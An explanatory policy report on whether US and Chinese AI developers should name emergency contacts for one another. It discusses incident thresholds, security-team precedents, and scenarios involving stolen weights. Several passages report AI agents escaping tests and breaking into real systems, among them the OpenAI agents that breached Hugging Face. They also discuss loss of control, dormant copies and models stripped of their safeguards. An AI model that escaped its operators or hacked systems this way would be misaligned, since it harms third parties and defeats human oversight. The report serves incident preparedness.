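# Emergency Points of Contact Between American and Chinese AI Companies

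## Background: AI companies in two rival countries and the risks they share

Most companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are based in the United States or China. They compete for customers and computing power, and both governments treat the contest as a matter of national strength. They also share risks, because an accident with one company's system can do damage in the other country. One proposed safeguard is for each company to designate a role as its emergency point of contact. A company in the other country could reach the person in that role, or a deputy, at any hour about an urgent safety event, such as an AI system acting outside its operator's control or the theft of a model.

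Most writing on emergency communication about AI between the United States and China concerns contact between the two governments. Companies also report incidents to their own authorities, usually because a law requires it. Direct contact between American and Chinese companies has received much less attention.

### The developers and their models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026, the leaders in the United States are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. The first four are large internet companies,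 and the others are younger firms that do little besides AI.

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a chosen partner controls. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can watch for abuse, quickly change the model or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward. The developer can release a safer version, but people can keep running the old copies.

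Companies increasingly deploy models as agents, which are models with tools that let them write and run code, use websites and work through a long task without a person approving each step. A runaway agent is one that acts on computers outside the limits its operator set and that the operator has not yet stopped.

Most leading American models are closed and many leading Chinese ones are open, apparently for mainly commercial reasons. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies are trying to build the most advanced models with the best chips and a fast-growing stock of data centers, and they mostly keep their designs secret, while China wants its cheaper, open models to be widely adopted around the world. A company that sells access to the best model has an obvious motive to keep the weights private. If a company is some months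 behind, and US-led restrictions cut its country off from the most advanced chips, it probably gains more by giving its model away so that developers everywhere get used to it. However, Amazon's Ergo is an American open-weight model, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the country needs more of them to counter China.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. By the same measure, Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4,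 and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

Other measures give different estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, which suggests that public tests overstate the open models' abilities. Rankings also change quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on another index, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of the then-current Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, all at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes'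 *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). None of these comparisons include models that companies have built but not released.

For emergency contact, the rough size of the lag between American and Chinese AI companies matters more than the exact figure. With a lag of a few months, a dangerous ability or strange failure that first appears in an American laboratory will probably appear in a Chinese one before long, and a warning could help the Chinese company.

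The nine Chinese developers released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in China Economic Review. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine models had such results available by the time they launched. The companies may have run tests privately. But an American firm that found one of these models doing something alarming would usually have no public test report to consult and would have to ask the developer.

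### How an accident at one company reaches the other country

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) that people can misuse AI to cause catastrophe anywhere, "whether a model is built in San Francisco or Shenzhen." He was arguing for talks between governments. His point also applies to companies, and to accidents as well as misuse, because the companies' products already run on the same machines.

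Downloadable models are the clearest way for a risk to spread from one country's companies to the other's. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen and that the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. If Alibaba's engineers discovered that a version of Qwen could be tricked into leaking customers' data, they could fix the copies on Alibaba's own servers but not those in San Francisco. They might not even know who has a copy, since anyone may download the file.

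Companies also depend on the same suppliers. Maxwell describes a recent breach at Cursor in which attackers used an access key that Fireworks, an outside AI provider, had exposed. The key gave them Cursor user data and let them send a malicious version of an Anthropic coding extension to as many as 5,000 people. No Chinese company appears in that account, but it shows how a mistake at one supplier can affect the users of a developer that did nothing wrong. When a customer uses both American and Chinese models, developers from both countries become part of the same supply chain.

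Offices in Shanghai and Chicago also use many of the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw in one of these programs affects both countries. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of developers' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Chinese open models have some of this skill too. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 used that interval to turn published fixes into working attacks on six releases. A runaway agent with abilities like these that started in one country could use them against much of the same software in the other.

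In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and data for developers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his staff first tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then fought the attack with an open model from China, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Delangue concluded that open models make companies safer. The incident also meant that Hugging Face depended on a Chinese company's product to defend itself against an American company's accident, and the people who knew that product best worked in China.

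In an emergency of this kind, the knowledge and access needed to respond are split among different parties. The developer knows how the model behaves and what safeguards it has, a hosting company can cut off the servers, and the victim sees the damage first. If they are in different countries and have never spoken, someone has to spend the first hours finding out whom to ask.

### The contact that already exists

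Much of the contact between Americans and Chinese who work on AI is Track II, meaning unofficial meetings between experts, company staff or former officials of rival countries. Singer convenes such dialogues. In April 2026 the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing arguing that both countries should worry about loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee reliably. They write in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they met researchers, officials and industry representatives, and came away believing that there is a basis for structured dialogue.

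That is the travelers' own assessment of their trip. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, is less hopeful. It found that Chinese authorities were still focused mainly on information security and content control, and judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support. It considered joint work against criminals and terrorists who might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons more promising. These findings concern regulators, and company engineers may see things differently, but Chinese companies work under those regulators.

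Some of the contact involves the developers directly. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Maxwell reports that one of the visitors, Kwan Yee Ng, said American researchers especially wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies take the risks.

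Such meetings can also go badly. At a closed-door Track II session that Carnegie hosted in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, which the company was withholding from the public. Anthropic refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and US officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, Telecomlive's summary of the newspaper's story.

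Nearly all of this contact goes through intermediaries and is scheduled in advance. An OpenAI engineer who met the Concordia delegation now has someone in Beijing to write to, which is somewhat useful. But nobody at Concordia can shut down a server at Moonshot or Alibaba, the companies that run Kimi and Qwen.

The companies have also made written promises. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The first signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organizers had approached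 Chinese firms beforehand, so lack of interest may not explain why the others were absent. In February 2025 the British government added names to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in the number of Chinese companies on the list, including MiniMax.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry. The wording is so similar to the Seoul text that Singer thinks the Seoul text inspired it. Under both, companies promise to test for severe threats, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and have internal structures to keep them secure. The Seoul text puts more weight on red lines that a model must not cross, while the Chinese text puts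 more on the security of data and infrastructure and has a separate provision on open-source projects. A revised Chinese framework in July 2025 added international cooperation on AI safety and the prevention of frontier risks, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site.

Companies have not always kept their safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai, the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, still had no published safety framework two years later, and neither did Alibaba's cloud division or DeepSeek. The same review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a red line. The 2024 promises cover how a company tests and secures its own models and what it discloses to governments and the public, but they don't require it to know whom to call at a competitor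 abroad.

### Whom to call

The idea of an emergency contact comes from remarks about diplomacy between governments. In early 2024, as Washington and Beijing prepared for official talks on AI, Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI at Carnegie, said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* that through such talks the two sides at least "learn who you need to call in an emergency." The talks did not achieve even that. When the delegations met in Geneva that year, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, as Singer recounts. The governments have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which was still in development in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

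Sheehan's remark applies at least as well to companies, whose staff run the models and would often be the first to see one misbehave. Whether it leads to anything practical depends on three questions:

- **Would a contact help?** A call is worth making only if the person who picks up can do something with the news that they could not have done without it.
- **Could companies staff it?** Someone with technical knowledge and the authority to act would have to be reachable at three in the morning, in a language both sides speak. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful capacity to respond to incidents, but finds no clear governance structure there or at DeepSeek.
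- **Would anyone use it?** Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and want the United States to keep its lead, even as they call for cooperation on safety, and Washington accuses Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models. An engineer with bad news about a model would be calling a competitor, in a country that her own government regards as a rival.

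## What a designated emergency contact is, and who has proposed one

No published proposal in English or Chinese appears to ask American and Chinese AI developers to name emergency contacts for each other. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI came close in September 2026, when they asked the UN Security Council for faster international warning about AI incidents. Computer security teams have also kept directories of one another's emergency addresses for decades. The account of a company contact below is therefore a reconstruction, mostly adapted from computer security practice to fit AI developers.

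### The parts of a contact

A designated emergency contact is a role with deputies, not a particular person, because people change jobs, take holidays and sleep. For example, Moonshot might give Anthropic the phone number of its duty officer for model incidents and decide internally who is on duty each night.

An emergency contact number has to come with a way to check who is calling. An impostor posing as an Alibaba engineer could talk an American company into shutting down a service or revealing what it knows about a break-in. Voice cloning has made a phone call weak proof of identity. Security teams deal with this by using pairs of cryptographic keys. Each team keeps a private key and shares a matching public key, which others can use to check that a message came from the holder of the private key. The two companies would have to exchange public keys before an emergency, preferably in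 person, and replace the keys when staff leave.

They would also agree on the form of the first message, so that nobody has to invent one (or wait for a lawyer to approve one) during an emergency. It could be very short:

- who is sending it, and how to call back;
- what the sender has seen, and when;
- technical identifiers, such as internet addresses, account names or a model's version number, so that the recipient can look for the same activity;
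- whether the event is still going on, and how sure the sender is;
- what the sender would like the recipient to do.

Suppose that engineers at Moonshot notice that an agent they were testing has got into servers at Amazon, but don't yet know how. They could still send Amazon a useful message with the start time, the addresses the agent connected from and a request to block them. This would reveal almost nothing about how Kimi works, and Moonshot wouldn't have to accept blame. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar principle in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, under which reporting a serious incident to regulators is not an admission of wrongdoing.

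A response time is a promise that someone who understands the message will acknowledge it within a set period, such as an hour. No company can promise a fix that quickly. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's forensic timeline, according to which the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took about 17,600 actions over five days, or nearly 150 an hour. At that rate, a one-day delay in the reply from someone who could help would have allowed about 3,500 more actions.

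The last part is a rule on how the recipient may use the information. A reasonable version would let the recipient protect its own systems and customers, and pass the message to suppliers who need it for that purpose. It would forbid using the message in advertising, in a lawsuit or to improve a competing model. Without such a rule, a company that warns a competitor about its own accident gives the competitor information it could use to win customers. Each side would have to say beforehand what it must pass on to its government, because a private promise cannot override the law.

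Existing informal contacts lack most of this. An engineer who met someone from a Chinese AI company at a conference does not know who covers for that person on holiday, whether anyone has promised to answer, or where her message will end up.

### Arrangements that are easy to confuse with it

A crisis line connects governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a line of this kind, a notification mechanism with China for AI incidents that affect national security (reported by Roytburg in September 2026). The official who answers it speaks for a state and would still have to phone a company to get a model switched off.

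Incident reports also go to a government, usually the company's own. In California, a developer must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury within 24 hours, according to Fortune (2026). Deadlines elsewhere are mostly longer. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to Zhang and colleagues. Under the European code, a company must report within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines suit an authority that will investigate and perhaps organize a public response, but they are too long for a company whose servers an agent is attacking, and none of these rules requires the developer to tell that company anything.

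Companies also routinely share information that isn't urgent. For example, OpenAI's plan for collective cyberdefense calls for sharing threat intelligence (notes on what attackers are doing) and tested playbooks (instructions for stopping them that have worked before). This information can wait for a weekly email, and if it went to the emergency number, the people on duty would soon start ignoring calls.

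Disclosing a software flaw is closer to an emergency call, because an outsider tells a company about a problem that only the company can fix. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a questionnaire on how AI developers manage risk, OpenAI says it encourages well-meaning outside researchers to test its systems through a bug bounty program, which pays people who report flaws. But a flaw may never have hurt anyone, and the finder commonly gives the company weeks or months to fix it before publishing. If somebody is already exploiting the flaw, the company might well want to hear about it on the emergency number.

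The same questionnaire includes a question on whether a company uses incident reports from other organizations, so the idea that developers should learn from each other's accidents is already part of an international form. It is much harder to arrange for companies to warn each other during an accident than to learn from reports afterward.

### What the company heads asked for at the United Nations

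On September 23, 2026, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had reached real outside systems during tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed cooperation in three areas, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was evaluation and verification, so that states could assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments. The third combined common standards for testing models with a notification system for AI incidents "significant to global security."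 Roytburg calls the notification system a global alert system and presents the three areas as successive steps, with the alert system last.

The order matters because verifying what another country's AI developers are doing is hard, and waiting for a solution could delay an alert system for years. Two companies can exchange phone numbers and keys without verifying anything about each other's models. Amodei's threshold of significance to global security is also high. A stolen model or an agent loose in one company's network might warrant an urgent call to the developer long before it met that threshold.

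The press accounts don't make clear who would send Amodei's alerts or who would receive them. He was speaking to governments, and *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) describes him as calling on the nations of the world to act. The natural reading is that states would notify other states, presumably after hearing from their companies. That arrangement wouldn't exclude companies, but it differs from one in which Anthropic could call Alibaba directly.

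Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Xinhua reported that he also asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share emerging vulnerabilities and threats. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) says the channels would be both governmental and private, and would carry reports of safety incidents. This is the closest anyone at the meeting came to proposing company contacts. The "technical experts" could be the engineers on duty at a frontier developer, but they could equally be academics or staff at a government testing institute. None of the accounts reports that Altman mentioned Chinese companies in this connection.

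His remarks followed a written proposal that OpenAI had published that week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* has a section on common measurements and incident reporting protocols, followed by one headed "The United States should lead." A Chinese developer could accept a common format for incident reports but still be reluctant to join a system that an American company had introduced in those terms. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI also treats countries as the parties, asking them to develop trusted channels for sharing findings about risk and to coordinate their responses to incidents.

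The two other invited speakers made related requests. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. A common definition would also help companies agree on when to call each other. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the complete records of what an agent did. Traces are excellent evidence for investigators, but they can expose customers' data and the developer's methods, which makes them unsuitable for a first message to a competitor. A company that expected to have to hand them over might also put off calling.

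*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, lists only Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue as invited speakers at the meeting. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), a story published that day in the state-run Global Times, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to brief the Council. We therefore know from the session what two American developers want, but almost nothing about whether a Chinese developer would want it too.

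The governments' replies were mixed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure" for AI. 尚 and 谭 reported that Russia's deputy ambassador insisted that dialogue on controlling AI be intergovernmental. An agreement between two companies to answer each other's calls creates no global structure, so Kratsios's objection does not obviously apply to it. The Russian position leaves companies out, but Russia would not be a party to a contact between companies in San Francisco and Beijing.

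### What the companies and researchers have asked for elsewhere

American developers have asked for more detailed rules at home. OpenAI wants Congress to require clear incident reporting and prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Fortune reported that OpenAI has also asked for a legal duty to monitor new models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. This monitoring matters for emergency contacts because a developer can't report an escaping agent it hasn't noticed.

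Anthropic has proposed rules for developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. The rules would not require them to tell foreign companies anything.

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also exploring a self-regulatory body for AI, modeled on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body could easily keep a list of emergency contacts for its members. But a Chinese developer would have reason to be wary of an organization modeled on an American financial regulator.

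Two academic papers deal with cooperation and emergencies more directly. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects the two governments could usefully discuss. They collected 44 documents, including laws, policy papers, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They marked each passage that described a risk or a way of governing AI, and graded how far the two countries' views overlapped. The overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. They also found agreement on the need for reliable systems and for transparency about algorithms.

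The study left out international declarations, in which countries tend to be agreeable, and used documents written for domestic readers, which makes the overlap more convincing. But the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, about two-thirds are Chinese, and the researchers settled grading disagreements by discussion, without formally measuring how often they agreed. The study gives some reason to think that engineers at Google DeepMind and Baidu would recognize the same event as a problem. It calls for diplomatic dialogue, which might eventually produce a common vocabulary for company contacts.

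Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and oblige frontier developers to maintain frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to specific precautions if its models reach dangerous levels of ability. China divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The proposed policies belong to the first two. Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes, as distinct from fire escapes. An emergency contact between companies is more like a fire escape, since it is useful mainly once an accident has begun.

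Their survey of Chinese rules covers emergency guidelines that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and call on companies to monitor continuously and act quickly when something goes wrong. A Chinese developer that follows them already has a process its staff could use to handle a warning from abroad. It also has a severity scale, which is part of what Altman asked for when he spoke of classifying incidents. American and Chinese companies could agree on how that scale corresponds to whatever American companies use, and include the severity level in the first message about an incident.

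### Working models

Other industries and institutions have already set up most of the arrangements that emergency contacts would need. The oldest example comes from computer security. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled a sizable part of the early internet, and system administrators struggled to find out whom to contact for help. Organizations then set up response teams, but the teams had trouble working together when another worm spread in 1989. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of member teams from more than 100 countries, including the security teams of large technology companies.

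To join FIRST, a team needs an existing member to vouch for it, and members can look up each other's contact details. Many teams also publish a standard description that lists their address, time zone, working hours and encryption key. FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show who a message may be shared with. A message marked red is only for the people who received it. Amber messages may be shared within the recipients' organization and, where needed, with its clients, green messages within the wider security community, and clear messages with anyone. AI companies could adopt all of these practices nearly unchanged, and the labels would cover much of the rule on how information may be used.

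FIRST also shows that Chinese and American teams can belong to one directory, since China's national response team, CNCERT, is a member. But in September 2019 FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export restrictions. A directory for AI companies could lose a member in the same way, possibly during a period of tension, when the others would most need to reach it.

The comparison with software flaws is also technically imperfect. A security team that finds a flaw in a web browser can usually describe it precisely, and a single update fixes it for everyone who installs it. A developer whose agent has started breaking into servers may not know why it did so, and may have no fix except switching it off. If the model is open-weight, the developer can switch off only its own copies. The first message about an AI incident therefore has to be useful even when the cause is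 unknown.

The United Nations has run a directory of cybersecurity contacts for governments since May 2024. More than 100 states have joined, and each may name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. UN staff periodically send the contacts a test message to check that they respond. AI companies could also name two contacts and test them regularly. A technical contact can judge whether a warning is credible, while a second person with more authority may have to approve a drastic step such as taking a service offline. Regular tests are probably the easiest safeguard to adopt, and they would catch phone numbers that no longer work. The directory itself is of limited use to AI developers because its members are states, participation is voluntary, and the official who answers for a country is unlikely to know how a particular company's agents behave.

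The Frontier Model Forum is the closest precedent in subject matter. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry group in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the Forum announced that all six competitors had voluntarily signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities in their models and safeguards, on threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and on model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

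None of the six is Chinese. The agreement also covers far more than emergencies, which would make it hard to extend to Chinese companies. A member that tells the others about a weakness in its safeguards is trusting them not to exploit it, and American developers worry about distillation by Chinese companies, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Moonshot or Alibaba joined, the existing members would probably share less. A separate agreement between American and Chinese developers could leave out weaknesses and model abilities, and cover only the first message about an event in progress, the time allowed for a reply, and how the recipient may use the message's contents.

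## Which events would justify a call

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has proposed a definition of an AI incident for a warning channel between the American and Chinese governments. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and endangers human life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Elmgren and Koh would also leave attacks clearly attributed to a state to other mechanisms.

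This threshold makes sense for officials, who should not call each other about small accidents. But like the one Amodei proposed at the UN, it is too high for companies because it excludes events that are still small. An agent that got into a competitor's servers an hour ago may not have endangered anyone yet, and nobody knows whether it will require a large response. Stolen weights pose a similar problem because the harm comes later, often where the developer cannot see it.

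*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applies them to ten incidents. Three kinds of event trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The researchers consider such early escalation justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. By contrast, they read California's law as treating stolen weights as a critical incident only after death, injury or property damage. They chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, so the exercise is better at exposing gaps in definitions than at showing how reliable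 the criteria are.

The IAPS definition is also too broad for companies because it includes events that a company in the other country could not help with. For example, it would cover an AI failure at an American water utility that contaminated a city's supply, but nobody at Moonshot could help unless the system ran on Moonshot's model, Kimi.

Other proposals set different thresholds. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would have governments tell each other within 48 hours about incidents that kill or seriously harm more than one person, cost over $200,000, or disrupt critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The cost threshold is low enough that an ordinary software failure at a medium-sized business could meet it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control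 and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A phone call between two companies would be most useful well before that point.

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that includes near misses. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren list shared definitions among the tasks for a standing dialogue between the two governments. As of mid-November 2026, the governments had not publicly said which incidents would trigger their own channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two companies have an easier task because they only need to agree on when to call each other.

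### Three questions before calling

A company could decide by answering three questions, and call only if the answer to each is yes:

1. Is time short?
2. Does the event touch the other company's systems or models?
3. Can that company do something useful sooner than its government or the public could?

Time is short if waiting until the next working day would probably worsen the damage. Developers can share less urgent information through the routine exchanges that NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes as ongoing and continuous. The question about systems and models keeps companies from calling each other about every frightening news event.

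The most important question is whether a call could lead to useful action, and that action can be small. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the closed models Hugging Face tried during the July break-in refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Only the models' developers could have made an exception, and an emergency contact would have given Hugging Face someone to ask for one.

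The questions don't cover how many people are in danger, because a company often can't know that in the first hour and because a serious event does not justify a call if the person who answers can't help.

| Event | Is time short? | Does it touch the other company? | Can that company act first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway agent on the other company's cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent running on the other company's open-weight model | Yes | Yes, through the model | Only if it hosts that copy or knows how to stop it |
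| Stolen closed weights on a host in the other country | Yes | Only if it owns the host | Yes, if it owns the host |
| Dangerous flaw in the other company's model | Only if someone is exploiting it or soon will | Yes | Yes for a closed model, partly for an open one |
| Criminals using both companies' models | Only if an attack is under way or close | Yes | Yes, on its own service |
| Suspected state attack | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |

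### Runaway agents

The clearest case for a call would be if an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and used a stolen password to run programs on servers at Alibaba, which sells cloud computing as well as developing Qwen. OpenAI could tell from its logs when the agent escaped, which addresses it contacted and perhaps which account it used. Alibaba could suspend the account and disconnect the servers, probably within minutes of confirming OpenAI's message.

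It is also fairly realistic. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Gruetzemacher's plan for much larger disasters separates containment, which means cutting off the data centers, networks and other infrastructure that an AI system needs, from removing the threat itself. Removal has to come before anyone lifts the containment, because the system may have left dormant copies elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to this small incident, so Alibaba should isolate the servers, preserve their disks and look for copies before letting the customer back in. Gruetzemacher also notes that if a system establishes itself across borders, countries will have to coordinate or act inside each other's territory without permission. A call to Alibaba is an easy way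 to coordinate while a call may still be enough.

The call would reveal that OpenAI had lost control of an agent and give Alibaba some idea of what the agent could do. Alibaba might learn more from the disks, which could hold the agent's notes and tools. OpenAI would want the rule on using information to cover what is on the disks as well as the message.

An agent running on the other company's open-weight model is harder to deal with. Suppose Google finds an intruder in its network, and files the intruder left behind suggest it is an agent running on Moonshot's model Kimi. Google doesn't know who started it, and Moonshot may not either. Moonshot can find and close the account if the agent uses its online service, but it can't switch off a copy that someone has downloaded and is running themselves.

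Moonshot's engineers might still know whether the model has behaved this way before, or which inputs tend to make it stop, but that knowledge may not apply to a modified copy. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that safeguards are almost completely absent from "abliterated" models, open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Google should therefore first call whoever hosts the agent's copy of the model. A call to Moonshot makes sense if Moonshot is the host, or if Google's own staff can't work out how to stop the agent. The call would reveal to Moonshot that an intruder had got into Google's network, and perhaps how Google had identified the model.

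### Stolen weights and the limits of a takedown

Suppose Anthropic discovers a copy of Claude's weights on a server rented from Alibaba. Anthropic could send Alibaba the server's address, the file's size and a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from the contents of Anthropic's own copy. If Alibaba calculated the same hash from the file on its server, the two files would almost certainly be identical, and Anthropic would not have to send any weights to prove it. Alibaba could take the file offline, search its other servers for files with the same hash and save the records of who had downloaded it.

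By calling Alibaba, Anthropic would tell a competitor where to find one of the most valuable files in the industry and confirm that it is genuine. Anthropic might reasonably call anyway, because strangers could already download the file and only Alibaba could quickly stop them. If the host were a company that doesn't develop AI, Anthropic should call the host instead. Calling Moonshot or DeepSeek would reveal the theft without getting the file removed.

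Many thefts would not produce this kind of evidence. In an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a thief would usually make no money by offering a stolen model to the public, because the original developer has more chips and can sell access more cheaply. A thief who wants the model for private use has good reason to keep it hidden. Anthropic would then know that the weights had been stolen but not whom to call.

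Unauthorized use of a closed model is easier to stop than theft of its weights. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos and used it on the day the company announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They appear not to have copied the weights, so Anthropic could shut them out by closing their access. Closing access would not stop someone from running weights they had already copied.

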